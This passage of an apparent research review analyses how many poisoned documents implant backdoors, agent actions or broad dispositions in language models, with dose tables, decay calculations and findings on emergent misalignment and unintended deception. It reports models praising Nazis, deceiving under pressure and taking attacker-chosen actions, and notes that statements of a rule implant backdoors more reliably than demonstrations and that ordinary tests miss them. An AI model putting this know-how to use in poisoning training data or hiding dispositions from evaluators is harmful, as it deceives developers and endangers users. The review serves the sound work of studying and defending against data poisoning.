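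They then pretrained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with short puzzles mixed in. In one puzzle, the model had to learn a hidden ranking of 100 words and say which of two words ranked higher. The puzzles appeared at rates from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches, and only the larger models learned the rare ones. At the same overall frequency, a model learned the puzzle less well when 100 examples arrived together every 100 batches than when one arrived in every batch.

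The team also compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would solve the puzzle, looking only at the neurons most involved in the puzzle. Their measure is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the 20-million-parameter model it averaged 0.10 and varied widely, so ordinary text kept disturbing those neurons. In the billion-parameter model it was practically zero.

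Huang and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same text, and the larger ones learned rare patterns more easily. Growth in model size may therefore have offset some of the dilution in Souly and colleagues' largest runs. The average distance between poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments grew from 48 million tokens in the smallest compute-optimal run to about a billion in the largest. If the largest model had forgotten as fast as a small one, the wider gaps might have prevented it from learning the backdoor. But the 600-million-parameter model needed about the same number of poisoned documents on corpora that differed fourfold in size, which suggests that it was already forgetting slowly over that range. Huang and colleagues caution that they did not test the largest models or small models trained for very long.

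Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million parameters mainly on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, and then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. The first model improved its Spanish without losing English, but the second could improve its Spanish only by losing English, because it had little capacity left. Among models of different sizes that had reached the same loss in pretraining, the larger ones forgot less. Some developers train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, and a lack of spare capacity may raise the number of documents needed to change such models' dispositions.

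### How many exposures a rare fact needs

Studies of factual knowledge also help show how many examples a model needs. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger models memorise their training data faster. There may be no clear point at which a model has learned a fact, so *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures recall as a curve over the number of times the model has encountered the fact. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) predicts recall from both model size and topic frequency.

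*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) gives some indication of how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact. It compares models pretrained with numbers stored in four bits with models that used the usual sixteen. The four-bit models needed more exposures per fact, and the gap was widest where recall was still incomplete. On synthetic text, the gap at the end of training was widest for facts that had appeared two to four times and had almost vanished for those that had appeared 32 times or more. On natural text, it was widest at about 32 exposures. This suggests that a model can learn a fact from a few exposures in uniform synthetic text but may need dozens in natural prose. The threshold of 100 to 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found is specific to their backdoor and documents, so other content will have a different threshold.

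The number of exposures is also an imperfect predictor. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that models learned 8 per cent of facts with one to ten mentions, but forgot 5.2 per cent of those with over a thousand. The models also learned the most facts in the last part of training, when the learning rate was lowest. If only the size of each weight update mattered, they should have learned the least then.

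### A calculation with accumulation and decay

A small calculation shows how the same process can produce either a constant count or a constant share. It is an original illustration and does not come from any of the studies. Suppose that each document adds strength a to a behaviour, and that this strength then decays at a rate λ per training step. N documents are spread evenly over T steps. A document that arrives at step t has T − t steps left in which to fade, so it contributes a·e^(−λ(T−t)) at the end. Summing over all documents gives

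final strength ≈ aN(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The exponential form has some support. Huang and colleagues analyse a single artificial neuron learning one common and one rare task, and show that each step on the common task shrinks the neuron's alignment with the rare one by a factor of about e^(−2η).

Whether the count or the share matters depends on λT, the total forgetting over the run. If λT is small, the fraction is close to 1 and the strength is about aN, so it depends on the count. If λT is large, the strength is about (a/λ)(N/T), where N/T is the number of these documents per step. With a fixed batch size, N/T is proportional to their share of the corpus, so the strength depends on the share.

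| λT | Strength left at the end | Change if the corpus doubles and N stays the same | Documents needed to make up for the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | falls by 5% | 1.05 times as many |
| 1 | 63% | falls by 32% | 1.5 times as many |
| 10 | 10% | falls by half | twice as many |

A count that stays constant over one range of corpus sizes may therefore rise at larger sizes, because T grows with the corpus. Souly and colleagues' thresholds imply that the number of documents needed grew less than 2.5-fold while the corpus grew 22-fold. If a and the decay per token were the same in every model, λT must have been below about 2.4 in the largest run. At that upper limit, a corpus the size of Olmo 3's (5.9 trillion tokens) would need about 20 times as many documents as the largest run. If λ were practically zero, it would need no more than that run. The training curves suggest that λ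 is closer to zero than to the upper limit, unless faster learning in the larger models masked some of the decay.

### How fast the effect fades in practice

Banaei and colleagues measured how quickly the effect of ordinary documents decays by scoring the model every 1,000 steps. A document kept 68 per cent of its peak effect after 1,000 to 2,000 further steps, 39 per cent after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19 per cent after 12,000 to 16,000. These figures are upper bounds, because the first measurement came on average about 500 steps after the model trained on the document. They imply a λT of roughly 3 to 6 over the whole midtraining stage, and in that range the share matters more than the count.

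The backdoors cannot have faded that quickly. The 39 per cent figure corresponds to roughly 8 to 13 billion tokens, close to the entire compute-optimal corpus of Souly and colleagues' 600-million-parameter model. At that rate, the number of documents needed should have nearly doubled between the half-size and double-size corpora, but it stayed about the same. The comparison is loose, because the models and training schedules differ, and because the probability of one document's exact wording differs from a pattern common to 250 documents. But it fits the idea that ordinary text overwrites traces of similar text much faster than it overwrites the response to a cue.

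In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues measured how a backdoor decays. They gave the model five batches of poisoned examples near the end of pretraining and then continued on clean text for about 1,000 steps. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically, with each doubling of the clean steps removing a similar amount. Exponential decay, as in the calculation above, would remove a similar proportion with every additional block of steps. If each document's contribution after s steps is a(1 − b ln s), the average over documents spread across T steps is a(1 − b(ln T − 1)). With b = 0.05 and T = 100,000, doubling the corpus would weaken the behaviour by about 7 per cent, whereas exponential decay would halve it. Logarithmic decay therefore keeps the required number of documents almost constant over a wide range of corpus sizes.

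A thousand steps is a short test, though, and the learning rate was at its lowest, which slows forgetting as well as learning. The success rate can also stay near 100 per cent for a while as the underlying behaviour weakens. In other runs, the team gave Pythia the same backdoor with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three success rates began near 100 per cent but fell at different speeds, and one that fell faster at first was higher than another after 3,000 steps, so no single λ describes all of them.

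### What this predicts for dispositions

Ordinary text does little to counteract the response to a rare cue, so λ should be low and the response should depend mostly on the count. Ordinary text can do more to counteract a change in a general disposition, such as how an AI system acts when someone tries to shut it down. Novels, news stories and forum arguments frequently describe AI systems, often as deceptive or hostile. Each of these documents can pull the model back, and a larger corpus contains more of them. The dose needed to shift such a disposition should therefore grow with the corpus, and γ should be closer to 1 than for a backdoor.

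Studies of how models recall facts suggest how the competition might work. *Predictable Confabulations* cites earlier research on "knowledge overshadowing", in which frequent knowledge suppresses the recall of related but rarer facts. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact after another by repeating statements of each. When the model could no longer answer questions about an earlier fact, the statement of that fact still kept about 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained, and most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. Contrary text may likewise hide a disposition without erasing it. In that case, a developer who tested only the model's behaviour would wrongly conclude that the effect of the added documents was gone.

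By the same reasoning, a disposition towards something that ordinary text never mentions, such as an invented company's rules, should need a roughly fixed number of documents, much as a backdoor does. Removing text about badly behaved AI systems from the corpus should also reduce the number of good examples needed, since they would have less to outweigh.

Placing the documents late in training should also help, because their effect has less time to fade. In the calculation above, with λT = 10, documents spread over the last tenth of training would keep 63 per cent of their effect instead of 10 per cent. But developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes each document's initial effect weaker. In Banaei and colleagues' run, the slower fading and the weaker initial effect cancelled out. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps had a peak effect of 0.084 and kept 21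 per cent of it, while those inserted after step 20,000 had a peak of 0.022 and kept 82 per cent, so both ended at about 0.018. Late documents would therefore have an advantage only if the learning rate were still reasonably high.

Researchers could test the main prediction by training models of one size on longer and longer corpora, each with the same number of documents about AI behaviour, and checking whether the shift in the misalignment rate shrinks as the corpus grows.

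## Is the number the same for harder behaviours?

Souly and colleagues implanted only simple behaviours. They left open whether more complex ones need more data and whether a backdoor from pretraining survives full post-training. A year later, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They worked with agents, which are models that run commands on a computer as well as write answers, and tried to make a finished agent take an action that an attacker had chosen.

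### An action that has to survive post-training

The team pretrained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1 per cent of that text, or about 100 million tokens. Every model then went through the same clean post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The team then tested each model on about 1,000 new requests containing the cue, with 32 attempts at each.

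The experiments used two kinds of cue. The rare cue never occurs in ordinary text, so an attacker has to place it where the agent will read it. The ordinary cue can appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. The table shows how often the trained agents took the implanted action, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Parameters | Ordinary cue, at least one hit in 32 tries | Ordinary cue, single try | Rare cue, at least one hit in 32 tries | Rare cue, single try |
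|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Counting a request as a success if the model takes the action in any of 32 tries makes sense for security, because an agent may encounter the cue many times and taking the action once is enough to do damage. But it exaggerates how firmly a model has learned the behaviour. In a single try, the largest model took the action about half the time on the ordinary cue and less than 2 per cent of the time on the rare one.

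The hits must also have been clustered, with the rare cue working repeatedly on a few requests and never on most of them. If every request with the cue had the same 1.8 per cent chance per try, 32 tries would produce at least one hit on 44 per cent of the requests (1 − 0.982³²). The measured figure was 10.5 per cent.

Success rose with model size on both cues, although results varied a lot between runs by chance. All three models trained on the same corpus, so the trend reflects differences between the models and doesn't measure the effect of dilution. It fits the evidence that larger networks retain rare patterns better. The smallest model may also have had less spare capacity, since it trained on 167 tokens per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest.

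Clean post-training did not remove the behaviour, and its first stage, supervised fine-tuning, made it show up more often. On the ordinary cue, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30 per cent straight after pretraining, with one run at 1 per cent and another at 85. It scored 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 after preference training and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to the test's format, which presents requests as a conversation. A base model has not yet learned that format, so a test at that stage can miss a backdoor that is already there.

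Reinforcement learning weakened the behaviour slightly in some runs. With the rare cue, the largest model's score fell from 13.8 to 10.5 per cent. But the post-training was light. The team capped fine-tuning examples at 4,096 tokens, so the fine-tuning set held at most about 600 million tokens, compared with about 45 billion in Olmo 3's post-training. The team did not include a midtraining stage and says its effect on a backdoor is unknown.

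Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks, and after post-training they took the action in at most 0.06 per cent of tries when the cue was absent. Models trained on clean data never took it.

### Stating a rule works better than showing it

The figures above come from documents that state the rule in prose, as if describing how a system is expected to behave. The team also tried demonstrations, sample conversations in which the cue appears and the assistant takes the action. Zhang and colleagues had used this form in their earlier pretraining study. Demonstrations made up the same 0.1 per cent of the corpus but barely worked. In the largest model, after all training, they succeeded on 3.2 per cent of requests with the ordinary cue, compared with 92.7 per cent for statements. With the rare cue, demonstrations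 never worked reliably at any model size.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a response to a particular kind of conversation, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, while a statement teaches something more like a belief about what a situation calls for. Clean post-training shows the model how to use its tools but gives it no reason to revise that belief. The demonstrations may also have failed partly because their conversation formats differed from the one in which the team later deployed the agents.

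The comparison may also be flawed because the model may have seen fewer separate demonstrations than statements. The team's description of how it generated the texts implies about 500,000 statements and 200,000 demonstrations, with the same total number of tokens. But a difference of two and a half times is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

This result matters for alignment pretraining, which mostly uses synthetic documents describing how an AI system behaves. It also means that we can't interpret a dose without knowing the form of the documents.

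### What smaller doses did

The team also tested doses far below 0.1 per cent. Its documents averaged about 200 tokens, since 50,000 of them made up 0.01 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 10 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their 250 documents held 420,000. A dose of 2,500 of the shorter documents holds roughly as many, about 500,000, and a dose of 250 holds only about an eighth of Souly and colleagues' total.

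The next table shows the rare-cue results, again as the percentage of requests with at least one hit in 32 tries after all training. In these runs, each model had its own roughly compute-optimal corpus.

| Documents (approximate tokens) | 600 million parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (50,000) | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
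| 2,500 (500,000) | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 (10 million) | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the ordinary cue, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes, and 2,500 had none at the two smaller sizes. The team did not test 2,500 or 50,000 documents with this cue on the largest model, the combination most likely to have worked. The strongest result in the study could therefore require anywhere between 250 and 500,000 documents.

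These numbers do not support any simple law. Each comes from a single training run, and at 4 billion parameters the smaller dose did better than one twenty times as large. The 1.4 per cent amounts to 14 requests out of 1,000. The middle model's 20.8 per cent is also hard to explain. In the main experiment the same model averaged only 4.0 per cent, though it trained on ten times as many poisoned documents and they made up four times as large a share of its corpus. Neither a constant count nor a constant share predicts that. The smaller corpus may have left the model less time to forget, or the result may be due to chance.

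For the largest model, going from 50,000 to about 500,000 documents from the same corpus raised the single-try rate from 0.04 to 3.96 per cent, about a hundredfold increase for ten times the data. When the effect rises this steeply, a dataset only a few times too small can appear to have no effect.

Post-training does not fully explain why the agent needed so much more data than Souly and colleagues' models, which they tested straight after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning and preference training with one million poisoned tokens in a corpus of the same size. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, 10 million tokens produced the action on fewer than 1% of requests. The models, documents and tests differed, but the gap suggests that the action is harder to implant than gibberish.

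### Fine-tuning thresholds from 15 examples to 1,000

Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that harder behaviours need more examples, and they take little enough compute that researchers can repeat them until they locate a threshold. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 50 to 90 examples were enough to implant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Implanting an agent's action took many more. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples implanted the action, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, but success became common from about 1,000.

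Here too, the outcome depended on the number of examples and not on their share of the data, but the number was roughly ten times as high as for GPT-3.5-turbo. Pallakonda and colleagues also show that chance matters a lot near a threshold. Four of their runs with the same data and almost the same final loss had attack success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent. The low-dose pretraining experiments were each run only once, and their results could have varied just as widely.

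A narrow classification task is at the easy end of the range. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained models to sort inputs into two classes and added poisoned examples that taught them to choose the wrong class on a cue. With 546 clean examples, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed about 23 to 25 poisoned ones, and a 7-billion-parameter model needed about 15. With only five, the larger model chose the wrong class 58 per cent of the time, while the smaller model never did. With a different cue, 25 poisoned examples produced an average success rate of 79 per cent in the smaller model instead of 100. Lelle trained only a small set of added parameters, and halving the size of that set also cut the success rate to 53 per cent.

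Some behaviours are harder to train than others. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with five types of cue, using the same settings throughout. On average, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave a fixed refusal on cue 92 per cent of the time, but slanted its opinion of a chosen subject only 33 per cent of the time. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 90 and 57 per cent. In the smaller model, the success rate for slanted opinions ranged from 5 to 65 per cent depending on the type of cue.

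### Do larger models need less?

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) supports Hu and colleagues' size trend across a wider range of models. The team fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5 to 2 per cent) were harmful. They tested three behaviours: answering harmful requests, expressing a political bias, and writing insecure code when given a cue. They scored each model from 0 to 1 before and after training and took the difference as the amount it had learned.

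Larger models learned more from the same data. After five passes, this trend was statistically significant for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022). The trend was in the same direction for insecure code but could have been chance (p = 0.129). The effect was moderate. If the regression used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher on harmful answers and 0.09 higher on political bias.

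Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less. Bowen and colleagues suspect that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually easy to poison, or that the result is partly due to Google training the family with a larger model as teacher. Without Gemma 2, the trend for larger models to learn more was significant for all three behaviours after five passes.

Every training set in the study had 5,000 examples, so the results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. The smallest share tested was 0.5 per cent, thousands of times the share that Souly and colleagues used in pretraining. The trend could arise because larger models learn more from each example, or because fine-tuning removes their earlier safety training more easily. If the second explanation is right, the trend would apply to harmful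 behaviour but might not apply to the good behaviour a developer wants to instil. Bowen and colleagues propose comparing the two kinds of behaviour.

Earlier work had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three sizes of the original LLaMA model on 16,000 short texts labelled by emotion. Their backdoor was more demanding than most because it had to respond only when two cues appeared together in the right places. They reported that the 7-billion-parameter model needed 480 poisoned examples (3 per cent of the data), the 13-billion model 800 (5 per cent) and the 30-billion model 1,600 (10 per cent). They reasoned that a larger model needs more data because it has more parameters to adjust.

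Their measurements are less orderly than that summary. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Poisoned share | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 70% | 51% |
| 3% | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| 5% | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

At the lowest dose, both larger models learned the backdoor better than the smallest. The case that the requirement rises with model size depends heavily on one result, the largest model's drop to 50 per cent at a 5 per cent share. Huang, Zhao and colleagues attribute such dips to the many counter-examples in their training data, which taught the models to ignore incomplete cues and may have led them to ignore the full cue too. They repeated the evaluation three times but do not report repeating the training, so chance could also explain the drop. The result is weak evidence that larger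 models are harder to poison, and the later experiments with more models outweigh it.

### A preference that larger models lose again

All these backdoors depend on a cue, except for two of the behaviours in Bowen and colleagues' study. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) implanted something closer to a disposition, a preference for one company over a competitor that was meant to appear whenever a question compared the two. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and used 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens to instil the preference. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

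At a share of 0.1 per cent, the preference shifted by about 20 percentage points in base models of every size. At 0.001 per cent, the shift grew with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The constant-share hypothesis predicts that these two shifts would be about equal.

| Tokens devoted to the preference | Parameters | Share of corpus | Shift in the base model |
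|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 points |

Models whose training corpora differed elevenfold in size shifted by nearly the same amount when they trained on nearly the same number of these tokens. Graf and colleagues did not make this conversion themselves, but it supports a constant count for a behaviour that needs no cue. Faster learning in the larger models could have hidden some dilution, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The tokens were also very repetitive, since they came from only 40 short texts per preference, and a developer's duplicate filters might remove most of them.

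Supervised fine-tuning on clean data then reversed the size trend, removing a larger proportion of the shift from larger models. At the 0.1 per cent share, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 per cent. Those two models kept shifts of 0.9 and 2.6 points, on a score based on 60 test comparisons.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite for a behaviour triggered by a cue, which survived clean post-training best in their largest model. The cue may explain the difference. Clean conversations, like ordinary text, have little effect on how a model responds to a cue, but they do change how it answers questions in general, which is where a preference without a cue appears. A larger model may learn this new way of answering more thoroughly. The experiments also covered different model sizes, and only Hu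 and colleagues tested models above 1.3 billion parameters.

Graf and colleagues also compared texts written as labelled conversations, as questions and answers, and without labels. All three formats worked about equally well in base models. After fine-tuning, the unlabelled texts had no remaining effect in the largest model, while the two labelled formats left shifts of a little over two points. So plain prose does not generally survive post-training better than other formats. The documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment probably helped because they stated a rule.

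### A constant for each behaviour

If the required dose is c × D^γ, where D is the size of the corpus, then γ describes how the dose grows with the corpus, and c depends on the behaviour being taught. The figure of 250 documents reflects both. Souly and colleagues' result concerns γ, which they found to be close to zero. Pallakonda and colleagues found the same for an agent's action in fine-tuning, and Graf and colleagues' results for base models are also consistent with this.

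The value of c varies widely. In fine-tuning alone, it ranges from about 15 examples for a mislabelled input to about 1,000 for an agent's action, and it changes with the cue, the form of the documents and the training procedure. In pretraining, about half a million tokens were enough to produce gibberish but had almost no effect on an agent's actions. No one has measured γ for an action that has to survive post-training, because Hu and colleagues used one corpus size for all their main runs and tested smaller doses only in single runs. Measuring it would take several runs of one model size at each of several corpus sizes, and even the smallest corpus would need enough documents for the behaviour to appear reliably.

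## Does a general disposition depend on the share of the data?

If ordinary examples of good behaviour counteract a bad general disposition, as predicted earlier, then whether a model develops one should depend on the share of bad examples in its training data. The best evidence comes from fine-tuning, where emergent misalignment is the behaviour researchers have measured most often.

### Broad misbehaviour from 6,000 narrow examples

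In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although nothing of the kind appeared in the training set (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Models trained on secure code did not do this. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misbehaviour was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

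To explain why narrow fine-tuning on bad answers can make a model broadly misaligned, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after such training. One pattern of activity, which they call the toxic persona feature, became much stronger. In ordinary text, it is active mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They infer that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens a malicious one because such a character would give the bad answers in the training set.

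On this account, the bad examples only have to make a character the model already knows more likely to appear. This would explain how a few thousand examples can change a model trained on a vast corpus. Good examples favour the usual assistant character, so the outcome should depend on the balance between good and bad examples.

### How few bad examples are enough

One way to test whether the number of bad examples matters is to train only on bad examples and use fewer and fewer of them. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using sets of 5,900 examples of wrong advice about cars, careers or education that Wang and colleagues had created. They trained mainly a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, with 12 runs for each setting, and another model graded its answers to 44 questions. After training on all the bad career advice, about 45 per cent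 of the answers were misaligned.

A random 5 per cent of the examples, or about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than the full set. One per cent, or 59 examples, produced very little. The share of bad data was 100 per cent in every run, so if misalignment depended on the share alone, the results would have been the same. There is evidently also a minimum number of bad examples, somewhere between 59 and 295 for this model and dataset.

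That minimum partly reflects the number of parameter updates. The team trained on 16 examples at a time, so 59 examples gave only four updates, compared with 19 for 295 examples and 369 for the full set. The learning rate also rose gradually over the first ten updates, so the smallest run probably ended before the rate reached its full value. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, training on the most influential 1 per cent recovered most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1 per cent still had almost no effect.

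The choice of examples mattered too. The team estimated each example's influence by comparing the parameter change it would cause with the change that makes misaligned answers more likely. One selection of 5 per cent of the data led to a misalignment rate of about 60 per cent, while another of the same size led to only 20 per cent. The number of bad examples is therefore a rough measure of their effect, even when they all come from the same dataset.

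Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar dependence on the length of training. They fine-tuned models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, 128 at a time, and tested them at intervals. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task after eight updates, or about 1,000 examples, but was not yet broadly misaligned. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last point at which the model was not yet broadly misaligned came after 8 to 36 updates. The broad disposition therefore took more training than the narrow behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment generally keeps rising as the loss on the training data falls, so two studies with the same number of bad examples can get different results because one trained for longer.

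### Mixing good examples with bad ones

Wang and colleagues fixed the size of the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of bad ones. With subtly wrong health advice, GPT-4o became broadly misaligned once 25 per cent of the examples (1,500) were bad. With insecure code, it became misaligned only at 75 per cent (4,500), and the effect was mild.

This design cannot separate count from share, but comparing it with the experiment by Paulo and colleagues helps a little. In that experiment, about 300 bad examples were enough to misalign a model trained on nothing else. In Wang and colleagues' health data, 300 bad examples mixed with 5,700 good ones left the misalignment score at zero. This suggests that the good examples suppressed the disposition, as a share law predicts. But the two teams used different models, subjects and graders, and Wang and colleagues' larger model received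 its 300 bad examples over many more updates.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used the same model and dataset size but found a different threshold. They mixed correct and incorrect examples about coding, finance, health and law, with 10 to 90 per cent of them incorrect. Broad misalignment became noticeable only above 75 per cent incorrect data for finance, health and law, and never appeared for code. The paper is inconsistent about lower shares, describing the effects of 10 to 25 per cent incorrect data as insignificant in one place and as a tenfold increase in dangerous answers in another. Its graphs are more consistent with its statement that misalignment needs a large majority of incorrect data. The two studies' thresholds for health advice therefore differ by a factor of three, so neither is a fixed property of GPT-4o.

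Much smaller shares of bad data can make a model less honest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added wrong medical advice to an ordinary set of instructions and answers. They then tested whether models under pressure would contradict what they say when asked plainly. Adding 1 per cent of bad data lowered the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B by 25 per cent and that of Llama-3.1-8B by 8 per cent, relative to the untouched models. A second test measured how often a model gives a deceptive final answer after accurate written reasoning. The table gives the results in per cent.

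| Bad examples relative to ordinary ones | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 18.9 |
| 2% | – | 22.8 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 25.0 |
| 10% | 26.0 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 23.5 | 26.3 |
| 30% | 30.6 | – |
| 50% | 26.7 | – |

Hu, Wang and colleagues conclude that Llama becomes clearly deceptive when about 30 per cent of its training data is bad, and Qwen when only 2 per cent is. The Llama threshold rests on one result, because at 50 per cent bad data the deception rate fell back to the level of the untouched model, 26.9 per cent. The trend for Qwen is steadier, but untouched Qwen already deceived 21.7 per cent of the time, so most of the rise at 2 per cent disappears if the baseline is that model and not one fine-tuned on ordinary data.

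### Why a gradual change can look like a threshold

A disposition may grow smoothly with the share of bad data and still seem to appear suddenly. A simple calculation, which does not come from any of the studies, shows how. Let p be the probability of a misaligned answer, and suppose that ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds, rises in proportion to the share s of bad examples:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −10 + 8s

With no bad examples, the model gives about one misaligned answer in 22,000. The rate rises to 0.03 per cent when a quarter of the data is bad, 0.25 per cent at half, 1.8 per cent at three quarters and 12 per cent when all of it is. An evaluator who samples a few hundred answers would probably see no misaligned ones until the share reached about three quarters, although each added bad example had raised the log-odds of a misaligned answer by the same amount.

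The effect of a small share of bad data is easier to detect when the behaviour is more common to begin with. With the same slope of 8, a share of 5 per cent raises a behaviour that already occurs 21 per cent of the time to 28 per cent, but raises the rare behaviour above only from 0.005 to 0.007 per cent. This could explain why 2 per cent bad data measurably affects deception under pressure, while broad malice seems to need 25 or 75 per cent.

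Wang and colleagues have evidence that the change begins before misaligned answers appear. When only 5 per cent of the training set was bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, for both code and health advice, but measured misalignment was still zero. The thresholds in these studies are therefore better read as the points where a particular test first detects a shift. A developer who finds no misaligned answers cannot conclude that the bad data had no effect.

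### Dilution can leave the behaviour tied to a context

Dubiński and colleagues found another way in which standard tests miss the effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the standard questions, less than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and less than 2.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data. The team then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training examples. With 20 per cent insecure code, 22.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2 per cent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. With 90 per cent, the figures were 25.0 and 43.3 per cent.

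The good conversations therefore taught the model when not to show the bad disposition, rather than removing it. In effect, the mixture turned a general disposition into something like a backdoor cued by a coding context. GPT-4o's behaviour in that context hardly changed as the share of bad data rose from 20 to 90 per cent, but its behaviour elsewhere depended on whether the mixture contained any good conversations. This resembles the contrast between cued and uncued behaviour in pretraining.

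Another experiment by the same team used recipes, with poisonous ingredients in the fish dishes and safe ones in all others. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions mentioned fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers to three of them between 1.4 and 8.7 per cent of the time.

These results also raise the question of which good data to count when calculating the share. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, and misalignment in conversation appeared at 75 per cent bad data. Dubiński and colleagues used conversations as the good data, and making them a tenth of the mixture was enough to keep ordinary conversation almost free of misalignment. Perhaps a good conversation is much stronger evidence about how to behave in conversation than a secure program. The graders also differed, so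 the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier argument that a disposition competes more with text on the same subject than with the corpus as a whole.

### Holding the number of bad examples fixed

The cleanest way to test whether the share matters is to keep the same bad examples and add good ones. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) did this with bad data on code, law, medicine and security, adding harmless instruction data in amounts from 1 to 50 per cent. Under a constant-count law, the added data should not help. Random good examples reduced broad misalignment, but only moderately, and large additions made the answers less coherent.

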